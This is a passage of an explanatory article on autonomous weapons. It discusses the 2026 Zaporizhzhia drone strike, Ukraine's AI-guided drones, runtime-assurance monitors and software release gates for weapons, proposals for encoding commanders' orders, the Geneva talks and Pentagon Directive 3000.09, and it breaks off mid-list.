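Suppose a pilot marks a military truck from 500 metres away and the drone flies at 25 m/s, so it needs 20 seconds to reach the truck. If the link fails after five seconds, the software flies the drone for the remaining 15. A person has chosen the truck, but nobody can call off the attack if civilians walk up to it. The software may also lose the truck behind a bus and start following the bus.

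In an area search, the operator instead gives the drone an area and a type of target, and the drone attacks something that matches. This is advance authorisation with the human out of the loop. The captain of an Aegis ship who authorises fire in advance can still turn a key to stop it, but the drone's operator cannot intervene after launch. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, has a definition of autonomous weapons that covers such a drone, because the user does not choose or even know the specific target, or exactly when and where the attack will happen.

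The risk depends heavily on what else is in the area. Suppose the software recognises 90% of military trucks and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for them. These numbers are invented:

| | District of a town | Road near the front |
|---|---|---|
| Military trucks present | 2 | 2 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 200 | 5 |
| Expected correct matches | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Expected false matches | 4 | 0.1 |
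| Share of matches that are civilian | 69% | 5% |

The same drone might be acceptable on the road but would be more likely to attack a civilian in the town. With last-mile guidance, the software doesn't have to tell military trucks from civilian ones, because the pilot has already done so, though pilots make mistakes too.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six Russian Molniyas, which are small, cheap fixed-wing drones, flew into Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation of the attack that The New York Times published on 24 August. It reports that Ukrainian officials and experts believe that an operator had programmed the drones to fly to a petrol station and that software was to choose what to hit there.

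The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that one drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded near people who were sheltering. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48.

| Conclusion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The drones had no link to an operator | Recovered drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and Ukrainian officials said the group transmitted no radio signals |
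| They carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small civilian computer | Reporters photographed the computers in two drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were |
| The software could recognise and attack certain types of object | Ukrainian experts said they had read this in unencrypted code |
| The drone that killed the three people was aiming at propane tanks | Investigators inferred this from the types of object in the code and the drone's route |
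| Software made the final choice of target | Investigators inferred this from the equipment, the code and the lack of a link |

Physical evidence supports the first two findings, but they do not prove that the drones chose targets. A drone flying to a fixed point could also operate without an antenna and navigate with a camera and computer. The case for autonomous targeting therefore depends mainly on the code, which only the Ukrainian side has described and Russia has not publicly confirmed.

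Meduza also notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article, whose reporters saw two other drones. It is reasonable to assume that a group of the same model carried the same equipment, but this is an inference. To confirm what happened in the last seconds, investigators would need a recording of which object the software had selected, and the published accounts mention no such recording.

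It is also unclear how much the software decided. Hindustan Times reports both that operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target and that they launched it towards a petrol station. Meduza and The Insider describe a specific station. If the station was the target, a person chose it and the software chose only where to hit it, but if the target was a propane tank, the software chose it. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, said, "Machines are making decisions to strike," but on this account someone in the Russian forces had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city.

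The drone hit a wall on the way to its target, so a recognition error probably did not cause the three deaths. Software that identified propane tanks perfectly could have killed the same people. A pilot with working video might have flown around the building or broken off the attack, though a piloted drone that lost its signal there might also have crashed. The strike shows that civilians can die even when neither the operator nor the software is targeting them.

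Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), called this the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. Drones had probably killed people in autonomous mode before. Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers that way as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

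Ukrainian investigators have also found the Jetson Orin in the V2U attack drone, in a version of the Shahed drone, and in the S-71M cruise missile. The computer can also handle navigation, so its presence does not show that all of these weapons choose their own targets.

In Zaporizhzhia, defenders have put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse drones' image recognition. Even if this works, people nearby don't know what the drone will do next. Depending on its default state, it might circle until its battery runs out or attack the next object that most resembles a tank.

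### How Ukraine uses AI guidance

The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, wrote in June 2025 that neither Russia nor Ukraine had yet used AI drones on the battlefield at scale. Ukraine's forces now use more than 70 models of AI and computer-vision systems to attack targets. The country's defence ministry claims that hits with AI guidance rose tenfold between the start of 2026 and September.

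The ministry's claim is based on the number of hits rather than the hit rate. If units flew ten times as many AI-guided drones with the same accuracy, hits would also rise tenfold. If the count is right, it is good evidence that use has grown, but little evidence of whether the guidance has improved. The claim also includes no figure for wrong targets.

In September the ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, tested guidance modules from seven companies. Each drone had to fly 2 km, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six passed and were recommended for procurement, according to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*.

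A drone that hits half the time would pass this test half the time, and one that hits 90% of the time would pass 97% of the time. Six of seven modules passed, which suggests that most of them hit more often than they miss, but three attempts are too few to distinguish a good module from an excellent one. The published conditions don't mention civilian or friendly vehicles, so they don't show whether the software attacks the right vehicle.

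The test may also have gone beyond last-mile guidance. The drone had to detect the vehicle and lock on to it, and the test conditions do not mention a pilot confirming the choice. With few changes, a module that can do this on an empty test range could search a road for any vehicle of that kind.

The ministry maintains that a person makes the decision "on use", according to the Ukrainian wording quoted in LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026). "Use" could mean using force against a particular target or only using the guidance. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) supports the second reading because it reports that the military will decide in specific missions whether to use the function. A person also makes that kind of decision before an area search.

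Ukraine's interceptor drones fit the stricter meaning. The ministry said in June that an operator selects an incoming attack drone and orders the engagement, and the interceptor can then complete the interception by itself. This arrangement seems easier to justify than one for attacking vehicles in a town, because the operator has little time and few other objects in the sky resemble the target.

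Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that the armed forces had also tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea against fuel storage and military equipment. Meduza describes these systems as choosing their own targets and mentions no deaths. The tests are consistent with the ministry's statement only if the human decision can be made before anyone knows the specific target.

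### Limits that work without a link

A commander can still restrict a drone that nobody can contact, but has to load every restriction before launch. One such restriction confines the drone's attacks to a set area. To apply it, the drone must be able to determine its position, and jamming can disrupt satellite navigation as well as the control link. A drone that estimated its position from speed and direction, with an error of 2% of the distance flown, would be 280 metres off after 14 km, which in a city could put it over the wrong street. Matching the ground below with stored images can correct this error, though smoke, snow or destroyed buildings may make the match harder.

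Civilians can still be inside even a perfectly placed boundary. The boundary also restricts only where the drone attacks, so the drone can still crash outside it. A tight boundary around the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would not have stopped the drone from hitting a building on the way.

A drone needs only a clock to enforce a time limit. The limit cancels an outdated order but doesn't account for changes before it expires. At 100 km/h, a drone takes more than eight minutes to fly 14 km, and a bus full of people can arrive in the last minute. A shorter limit reduces this risk but gives the drone less time to search.

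Restricting the type of target works best when civilians rarely own anything similar. Limiting a drone to armoured vehicles is much safer than letting it attack any vehicle. But the software can still misidentify an object, and a correct identification may not be enough. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed armour, so a drone that correctly identifies a tank's model may still attack a friendly one. It may also attack a tank whose crew is trying to surrender, because the tank still matches the permitted target type.

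Designers can add abort conditions, which make the drone break off an attack if, for example, it loses sight of the target, can't identify it with enough confidence, or detects a person nearby. These conditions cover only situations that the designers foresaw and the sensors can detect. A camera can't show whether people are behind a wall or whether a ceasefire began five minutes ago. Stricter conditions also make the drone easier to defeat, since an enemy who learns that it avoids people could put mannequins on vehicles.

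If a drone finds no target, self-destruction stops it from flying on with a live warhead or falling intact into enemy hands. But the drone explodes wherever it is, which may be above a house. The mechanism can also fail. In Zaporizhzhia, some of the drones did not detonate even when they attacked. Flying to an empty field and disarming the warhead would be safer for people below, if the drone can still find the field.

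A separate monitor can enforce some of these limits even if the main software fails, a method called runtime assurance. But it cannot replace a recall order, which requires a signal. If a drone is set to attack unless recalled, enemy jamming blocks the recall and the attack goes ahead. Requiring a continuous permission signal is safer for civilians, but jamming then stops every attack, so armies lose most of the advantage that led them to remove the link.

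### What states agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 12 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Separate protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties can make decisions only by consensus.

In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument without deciding in advance what kind it would be (United Nations, 2025). The group's chair told a preparatory meeting that it had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, 2026). States could therefore agree on a text about limits while disagreeing on whether those limits should be binding.

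Support for a treaty had grown quickly. During one week of talks in March, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the convention among them, just over half of all its parties. The UN General Assembly had already called on the parties, in resolution 80/57, to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

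The ICRC wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. In a working paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) also proposed limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", which are things that are military in themselves, such as tanks and artillery. A petrol station can become a lawful target through its use, for example if it supplies an army, but that use is hard to establish with a camera.

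This rule would probably have prohibited a drone from searching for propane tanks at a petrol station, even if it could recognize them perfectly. It might also have restricted Ukraine's tests against fuel depots in Crimea, depending on whether they belonged to the military. It would not prevent a drone from mistaking a tractor for a tank or from crashing into a house.

The review conference opened on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

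The parties agreed instead to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an instrument. The conference's Swiss president told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The Turkish outlet Anews reports that the expert group will develop the instrument and recommend its legal nature, which could be a binding protocol. The agreement creates no new restrictions, but the existing law of armed conflict applies to these weapons.

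AFP reports that a majority of states favoured a binding agreement, while countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant to be bound. The Pentagon's directive defines autonomous weapons in almost the same words as the ICRC, so the definition alone does not explain American reluctance. China has supported negotiations under the convention. India has argued against a blanket ban on military AI and for rules on how armed forces use the weapons and on their effects.

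Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and urged states to act on an October resolution, backed by 163 states in a General Assembly committee, that called for negotiations. The mandate does leave the option of a binding instrument open, but any party can still block it in two years. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, though the United States and Russia have joined neither of those treaties.

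A binding rule would also be hard to enforce. A drone that follows a marked target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that searches for its own, and differ only in its software and in whether a person made the final choice. Hindustan Times notes that two major export-control arrangements, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, do not cover autonomy software for small drones or the chips that run it. Inspectors might therefore have to rely on wreckage. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the drones' code because it was unencrypted, but a government that wanted to hide a violation could easily encrypt it.

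## Software that checks each action against a commander's orders

A commander can load limits on area, time and target type into a drone, but a mistake in the drone's main software may cause it to break them. Runtime assurance adds a simple, tested monitor that overrides the complex main software when its next action would break a limit. Aircraft already use this method to avoid hitting the ground. Several researchers now want similar software to check weapons against a commander's orders. That is harder, because no instrument can measure whether a truck is a lawful target the way an altimeter measures height.

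### How runtime assurance works

A complex controller, which may be a pilot or a neural network, proposes a command, and a monitor predicts whether the command would break a limit. If so, the monitor transfers control to a safe fallback, a much simpler controller that engineers have verified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The neural network can propose any command, but the machine receives it only while the monitor's conditions hold.

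The fallback doesn't have to complete the mission. On an F-16 fighter, the system that prevents crashes into the ground only levels the wings and pulls up. Engineers can test a manoeuvre that simple far more thoroughly than a neural network that can fly a dogfight.

The monitor also has to act while the fallback can still work. Suppose a jet flies at 200 m/s straight at a boundary it must not cross, and the fallback is a level turn. The radius of the turn is:

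radius = speed² ÷ (9.81 × tangent of the bank angle)

At a bank of 60 degrees, the jet's turning radius is about 2.4 km. A monitor that intervenes only when the jet is 2 km from the boundary is too late, even though the jet has not yet broken any limit. Banking to 75 degrees cuts the radius to about 1.1 km but subjects the pilot to nearly four times the force of gravity.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a system of this kind on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for experiments. The software, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates a level turn from the jet's current position and checks whether any point on that path would break a limit. As the margin shrinks, it mixes more of the turn into the pilot's commands instead of taking over all at once. In September 2024, the team flew 14 tests over five flights, in which a pilot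 deliberately tried to break the limits. The jet stayed inside its boundary and between 18,700 and 22,700 feet.

The jet briefly exceeded its g-limits by fractions of a g because its controls responded in a more complicated way than the software's model assumed. The mathematical guarantee applies to the model, so it protects the aircraft only as well as the model matches the aircraft's behavior. The jet also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. The first author runs a company that sells this kind of software, so an independent replication would be useful.

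A human flew all 14 tests. AI agents have also flown the X-62A, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023, with safety pilots on board who could take over. Singletary and colleagues designed Guardrails to supervise AI pilots too, but the 14 tests don't show how well it would do so. A neural network might press against the limits in ways a test pilot would not think of.

### Separate software for flight, mission and weapons

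The software of an uncrewed combat aircraft can have three separate parts. Flight software keeps the aircraft in the air. Mission software chooses where to go, which sensors to use and which targets to propose. Weapon-release software controls whether a firing signal reaches the weapon. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is developing uncrewed jets to accompany crewed fighters. It uses a government-owned standard to keep mission software separate from the aircraft, so the Air Force can change the supplier of one without replacing the other. Air Force leaders have said that people will make the decisions about lethal force.

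Separation also makes testing easier. Developers may update the mission software every few weeks. If it shared code with weapon release, testers would have to re-examine the release function after each update. A short, separate release program can stay the same through these updates.

The release program needs a way to physically block the firing signal, as the key on an Aegis ship does. It also needs its own data, because if it gets the aircraft's position and the target's identity from the mission software, it will repeat that software's mistakes. A second satellite receiver can provide an independent position. Identifying the target independently is harder, and might require another kind of sensor and a recognition program trained on different images.

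### A gate for one engagement

Suppose that an uncrewed aircraft is searching for mobile rocket launchers that have been firing at a town. Its release software contains an invented rule:

> Release a weapon only if the target is a rocket launcher; it is inside the marked area and more than 300 m from every site on the no-strike list; the order has not expired; there is no sign of a friendly unit within 1 km; the expected number of civilian deaths is below 0.5; and the officer's authorisation is in force. Otherwise, hold fire and refer the case to the officer.

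The officer authorises attacks on launchers as a class, and the aircraft must receive a renewal every minute. This is an advance authorisation, much like an Aegis doctrine statement, but the officer can stop the attacks by not renewing it.

Three targets appear during the morning:

| Condition | Launcher in an orchard | Crane lorry on a farm | Launcher near a new clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launcher | 96% confidence: met | 94% confidence: met, wrongly | 97% confidence: met |
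| Allowed area, no listed site within 300 m | Met | Met | Met, according to the aircraft's copy of the list |
| Order valid until 10:00 | 08:20: met | 08:45: met | 09:10: met |
| No sign of a friendly unit | Met | Met | Met |
| Fewer than 0.5 expected civilian deaths | 0.1: met | 0.2: met, wrongly | 0.1: met, wrongly |
| Live authorisation | Met | Met | Met |
| Result | The aircraft attacks a launcher | The aircraft attacks a civilian lorry | The aircraft attacks a launcher and endangers patients |

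In the orchard, the gate works as the officer intended. On the farm, the recognition software mistakes a folded crane for launch tubes. It therefore counts the two farm workers in the cab as a rocket crew and leaves them out of the harm estimate, which should be at least two. This one mistake causes two of the six conditions to be met wrongly, and the other four do not test what the vehicle is.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that additional safeguards work best when they fail independently, as the two-key rule for nuclear missiles assumes. Conditions that rely on the same identification can fail together if it is wrong, so a gate with six conditions can look much safer than it is.

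Requiring 95% confidence would have saved this lorry, but the next one might score 97%. A better condition would be that the aircraft, or a radar on the ground, has detected the vehicle firing a rocket in the last ten minutes, which crane lorries don't do. The disadvantage is that the aircraft can't attack a launcher until the launcher has fired once.

The third target really is a launcher. The aircraft loaded its no-strike list at 05:00. At 07:10, headquarters added the clinic, which is 150 m from where the launcher now stands. The link carries the short authorisation messages but does not update the list. The harm estimate uses the same outdated data, which still lists the clinic as an empty warehouse.

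This fault is easy to fix. Each renewal could include the version number of the latest list, and the gate could block the strike if the aircraft's copy is older. But that would not protect a clinic that nobody has reported, or a site whose database entry has been wrong for years, like the school in Minab.

The condition about friendly units has a different weakness, because a broken receiver also detects no friendly signals. The gate therefore needs to distinguish "no", "yes" and "unknown", and hold fire on "unknown". It should count silence as evidence only after the receiver has detected a known test signal. The crew of the Gettysburg had no warning that their IFF system was faulty.

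When the gate refers a case, the officer needs to see which condition failed and the evidence for the others. Under the design by Blycha and colleagues, approval covers only the specific act that the officer reviewed. If the launcher then drives up to a house, the aircraft needs a new approval. Because officers who receive too many referrals may start approving them by reflex, the design limits what the system may do or adds a second approver when referrals surge.

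### Four proposals for putting orders into software

Someone has to set the conditions that the software checks. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an advance control directive, modelled on the advance care directive in which patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. The control directive would record what an autonomous system may do when nobody can intervene. A commander would write it with lawyers, engineers and other experts after working through possible situations in simulation.

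The simulation would slow down a system that reacts in milliseconds so that people could examine each decision, and speed up an undersea vehicle that may do nothing for weeks. Devitt also wants directives to cover inaction, such as whether a hidden vessel should reveal its position to help people on a stranded ship.

The medical comparison is limited because patients consent to their own treatment, while the people a weapon may kill have not consented. A doctor can also interpret the patient's directive and ask the family about anything unclear, which a missile cannot do. The comparison is more useful as an argument for careful preparation, since a directive written after a commander has worked through many simulated cases is better evidence of what the commander wanted than a form signed just before a mission.

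In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano, who had described how human judgement moves earlier as autonomy rises, propose a way to build that judgement into software. They argue that approval of the final strike comes too late, because algorithms have already positioned forces and ranked targets by then. Their model would express the commander's intent as constraints and weights that influence every automated decision before the strike.

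The paper describes a system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f). Low frequencies represent things that change slowly, such as the purpose of the mission, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part of the spectrum to produce S(f). For example, a commander who wants caution could weaken the quick reactions. The paper defines S(f) inconsistently, as the system's resulting behaviour in the text and as supervisory constraints in the diagram's caption.

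Weights are also a poor way to express a prohibition. If the software gains ten points for destroying a launcher and loses eight for hitting a protected site, it will carry out an attack that does both. The commander would need a constraint that no number of points can outweigh. Weakening quick reactions could be dangerous too, because a soldier raising his hands is a sudden local event that should stop an attack immediately.

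Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, worry about a different threat to a commander's authority, the company that supplies the AI model. A supplier can change the model, restrict its use or withdraw it. They would let commercial models analyse data and suggest options, but keep the rules, records and final authorisation in software that the state controls. Their design has four properties:

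- Contestability: authorised people can reject or override an output without breaking the workflow.
- Traceability: they can see which model, version, data and rules produced it.
- Escalation: unclear or serious cases automatically go to a higher level.
- Non-self-execution: a model's output cannot directly trigger the use of force.

All four would have been useful for a system like Maven. With traceability, a reviewer could have seen how old the data on the Minab school was, and with contestability, the reviewer could have removed the school from the list without holding up the other targets. But non-self-execution would require a person to act before each use of force that a model proposes, and a ship's crew may not have time to do that.

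Blycha and colleagues' Autonomy Under Law Architecture is closest to the gate in the worked example. It turns rules of engagement and the mission plan into clauses that software can evaluate before each action. The software then allows the action, denies it or refers it to a person. For some attacks, the clauses can require separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer.

The architecture delegates authority through digital credentials that can only become narrower with each delegation. Suppose a commander may attack launchers and radars across 400 square kilometres for six hours. The commander gives the software coordinating a group of drones authority over launchers only, in 100 square kilometres, for two hours. That software can give one drone authority over 10 square kilometres for 30 minutes, but cannot authorise it to attack a radar. If the commander revokes the coordinating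 software's credential, every credential derived from it also becomes invalid.

A drone that has lost its link won't receive the revocation. If its credential lasts 30 minutes and the commander revokes the authority after five, the drone may go on attacking for another 25. A ten-minute credential would cut this to five minutes, but the drone would have to stop sooner whenever it was out of contact. While disconnected, it also works from its last copy of the orders, which is why the aircraft failed to account for the clinic.

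| Proposal | Who or what applies the orders during the mission | What its authors report having built or tested |
|---|---|---|
| Advance control directives | The autonomous system, within a directive that a commander signed | Nothing; a proposed method |
| Synthesized Command and Control | Constraints and weights throughout the software | No test; work on the mathematics continues |
| Decision sovereignty | State-controlled software, then an authorised person | Nothing; a conceptual design |
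| Autonomy Under Law Architecture | Software that checks each action, with credentials that narrow | Simulations under way, without published results |

There is therefore no published evidence that any of the four prevents wrongful attacks. Wei and Shu also keep the inner workings of their system secret, so outsiders cannot test them. Blycha and colleagues used simulations to compare the harm AI agents cause with and without their architecture, but left lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Their example of a military mission plan is for a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains.

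The proposals also fit together, although they use different terms. A commander could use simulation to choose the limits, progressively narrower credentials to distribute them, and a state-controlled gate to enforce them regardless of which company's model proposed the target. The spectrum model adds the least because its paper does not yet show how an actual order would become a set of weights.

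### Rules that a computer can check

Limits on time and area are the easiest rules to compute, but somebody has to define the area precisely. If an officer orders that weapons land at least 300 m from a hospital, and a programmer measures from the centre of the hospital's 250 m wide site, a weapon may land 175 m from the site's outer wall. An officer and a programmer should therefore check each rule together on a map before the commander signs it.

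Software can also check a target's class, but its answer is only probable, and a high confidence score does not prove that the classification is correct.

Proportionality requires a judgement about whether the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can estimate how many civilians an attack would kill, but a limit that an officer set in the morning does not change with the value of the target. It allows the same number of deaths whether an enemy rocket launcher is about to fire at a town or has run out of rockets. The fixed limits reported in Gaza have the same weakness.

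Surrender is also difficult because it can take many forms. A soldier who raises his hands and leaves his rifle on the ground is fairly easy to recognise, at least in clear video. But a tank crew may try to surrender by turning the gun away and stopping, or by driving slowly towards the enemy with a cloth tied to the hatch. And soldiers who want to surrender can't know which gestures the software recognises.

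The commander's intent is even harder to check. Intent expresses an operation's "purpose, method and end state", according to Australian military doctrine quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026). Suppose the purpose is to let people leave a besieged town, and a launcher stops on the only bridge out. An attack on the launcher could meet all six conditions and still destroy the bridge. A lieutenant who understood the purpose would probably wait for the launcher to move.

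A language model might detect the conflict if it could compare the proposed attack with the written order. Blycha and colleagues allow such software to assess standards written in ordinary language, but leave judgements of distinction and proportionality to the commander and legal officer.

Software can still help with these questions if it is only allowed to stop an attack. A program that detects raised hands can make the weapon hold fire, but a failure to detect them shouldn't count as proof that nobody is surrendering. An estimate above the limit can block a strike, but one below it doesn't settle whether the strike is proportionate. Blycha and colleagues apply a similar principle to the part of their design that learns from officers' decisions. That part can restrict an AI agent's authority or request another approval, but it cannot expand the agent's authority.

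Under this approach, the positive judgement must come from a person or a sufficiently narrow authorisation. In the example gate, the officer made that judgement when authorising attacks on launchers in that area. It may have been sound for an empty orchard but not for a farm during harvest.

### When holding fire is dangerous

Runtime assurance depends on a safe fallback. A jet near a boundary can make a level turn. For a planned strike on a building, the fallback is to hold fire, because the building will usually still be there after an officer has looked again.

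Holding fire can still lead to deaths. If a launcher has a 10% chance of killing five people before the aircraft gets another opportunity to attack, holding fire results in an average of 0.5 deaths. But the aircraft can keep following the launcher while an officer decides, and a mistaken attack cannot be undone.

A ship that may be under missile attack has no safe fallback, because either firing or holding fire may kill people. The better choice depends on how likely the approaching object is to be a missile.

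The two disasters in the Gulf allow a rough estimate of how likely an attack should be before a captain fires. The missiles that hit the Stark killed 37 people, and the Vincennes killed 290. Based on those death tolls alone, a captain who wanted to minimise deaths should fire only if the chance of an attack was above 290 ÷ (290 + 37), or about 89%. If a hit would kill 300 of the crew, the threshold falls to 49%. Counting the loss of the ship and the danger to other ships it protects would lower the threshold further.

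For a track that fits the description of a sea-skimming missile, the probability is near 100%, so firing is the better default with either figure. For an aircraft climbing out of an airport that airliners use, the probability may be far below 49%, so the same ship needs different defaults for different tracks.

It also matters what has gone wrong:

| Problem | Planned strike on a building | Ship facing a sea-skimming missile |
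|---|---|---|
| The officer does not answer | Hold fire and refer the case upward | Fire, if the captain authorised this class beforehand |
| The data conflict, for example because of a valid friendly reply | Hold fire and refer the case upward | Hold this shot, alert the crew and launch decoys |
| The checking software fails | Hold fire | Sound an alarm and let the crew fire manually |

The ship can use decoys and jamming while the check continues, because they may draw a missile away and won't kill anyone if the object turns out to be an airliner. They don't always work, so the crew still has to decide whether to fire.

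An enemy who learns the default can exploit it. If the gate holds fire whenever it receives a friendly signal, the enemy will try to copy one. If a ship fires whenever its officer fails to answer, the enemy may try to provoke it into shooting at a civilian aircraft. In a related point, Wei and Shu argue that a system that stops when its AI model becomes unavailable may be safer than one that carries on, but is brittle if nothing can replace the model.

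### Cases that nobody foresaw

The argument for fixing rules beforehand is that people think better when they are not under attack. A team with three weeks to write the rules can debate them, consult a lawyer and run simulations. Blycha and colleagues compare this to setting the prices at which a computer will trade shares. The computer makes each trade, but the person who set the prices has decided what it may do and is responsible for the result.

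The comparison with stock trading works best when the commander's rule is as exact as a share price. "Buy below $20" has a fixed meaning, but the meaning of "attack rocket launchers" depends on what the software classifies as a launcher. A mistaken attack can also kill people, whereas money lost on a bad trade can often be repaid.

The main objection is that no rule can cover a situation its author did not imagine. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their clauses do not restrict anything the drafters left out. Devitt cites the Battle of Goose Green in the 1982 Falklands War, where a detailed plan with fixed phases nearly led to disaster for the British, but they had people on the ground who could abandon it.

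Hepworth and colleagues think that insisting on human control of each action assumes that machines have little autonomy and that officers micromanage them. They prefer mission command, which developed from general directives like Moltke's. But a software gate that checks each action against an order enforces the letter of that order, so it resembles the detailed orders that mission command was supposed to replace.

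A designer could make the gate refer unfamiliar cases to a person, but this works only if the gate detects that something is unusual, such as a vehicle it can't identify or a position on the edge of the allowed area. It would not have saved the farm workers, because the software classified their lorry as an ordinary launcher, and the worst mistakes may be ones like this that appear normal.

Rules set in advance therefore preserve a commander's authority fairly well against a sea-skimming missile, which little else resembles, but less well in a town, where many civilian objects may fit the target description and people can change what they are doing within a minute.

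Armed forces could test how well a set of rules represents the judgement of the commander who signed it. One team would write the rules, and a second team would build simulated cases without showing them to the first. The cases would include a disguised ambulance, a crew trying to surrender and a clinic that opened that morning. After the simulation, the commander would review every attack the gate allowed, with no time limit and with each target correctly identified. If the gate allowed 200 attacks and the commander would have refused 30, the rules misrepresented the commander's judgement in 15% of the allowed attacks. The commander would also need to review the attacks the gate blocked, as a test of human reviewers has to count the valid targets they reject.

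## United States rules on delegating force, and the dispute with Anthropic

In the United States, an autonomous weapon has to meet the rules in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, before any commander can load limits into it. The directive requires senior officials to approve certain weapons and sets standards for designers and testers to meet. It does not ban any kind of weapon, although Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes a widespread belief, even inside the Pentagon, that it does.

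The directive applies only to the Pentagon. When the current edition appeared in 2023, the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic noted that it doesn't cover the CIA, even though the agency has also used armed drones abroad.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must allow the people who command and operate it to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense did not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop or on the loop. Reviewers check whether the design lets people exercise judgement when they plan an attack and use the weapon. An officer who chooses the area, the hours and the type of target before launch may therefore have exercised enough judgement, even if nobody can intervene afterwards.

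The phrase dates from the first edition, in 2012. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, calls the 2023 text the first major update since then. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing the chance to clear up the ambiguity. Some flexibility is useful, because a level of judgement that suits a strike on a building would leave a ship defenceless against a supersonic missile. But two reviewers could disagree about whether the same drone complies, and the phrase would not settle which of them was right.

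Other duties are more concrete. Tests must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will keep to the commander's limits on time and area and will work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon's display must give clear feedback on the state of the system. The crew of the Gettysburg lacked that feedback when their IFF was failing. After a software change, testers must check that the critical safety features still work.

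Much of this is meant to prevent unintended engagements, which the directive defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The definition also covers collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The Tornado shootdown fits the definition well, since the Patriot crew meant to destroy a missile. The Vincennes shootdown is harder to classify because Captain Rogers intended to fire at that aircraft but did not intend to fire at an airliner.

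The directive requires reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and specifies that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but gives no number for "acceptable" itself.

The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it probably doesn't cover most AI decision-support software, including Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that connects sensors to shooters as a weapon system in its own right. The strike on the school in Minab shows why this matters, because the missiles went where people had sent them and the error was in the database. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also argues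 for updating the definitions.

### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research under secretary's place.

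In the first review, officials examine the design and the plans. They verify, for instance, that the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for the risk to everything else nearby, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. In the second, they look for results, such as tests under realistic conditions, trained operators, and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it doesn't work as intended.

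A modified weapon needs both reviews again if it differs so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures can have this effect. The directive does not specify how large the change must be. If a weapon received new software every few weeks, someone would have to make that judgement with each update.

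Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior review:

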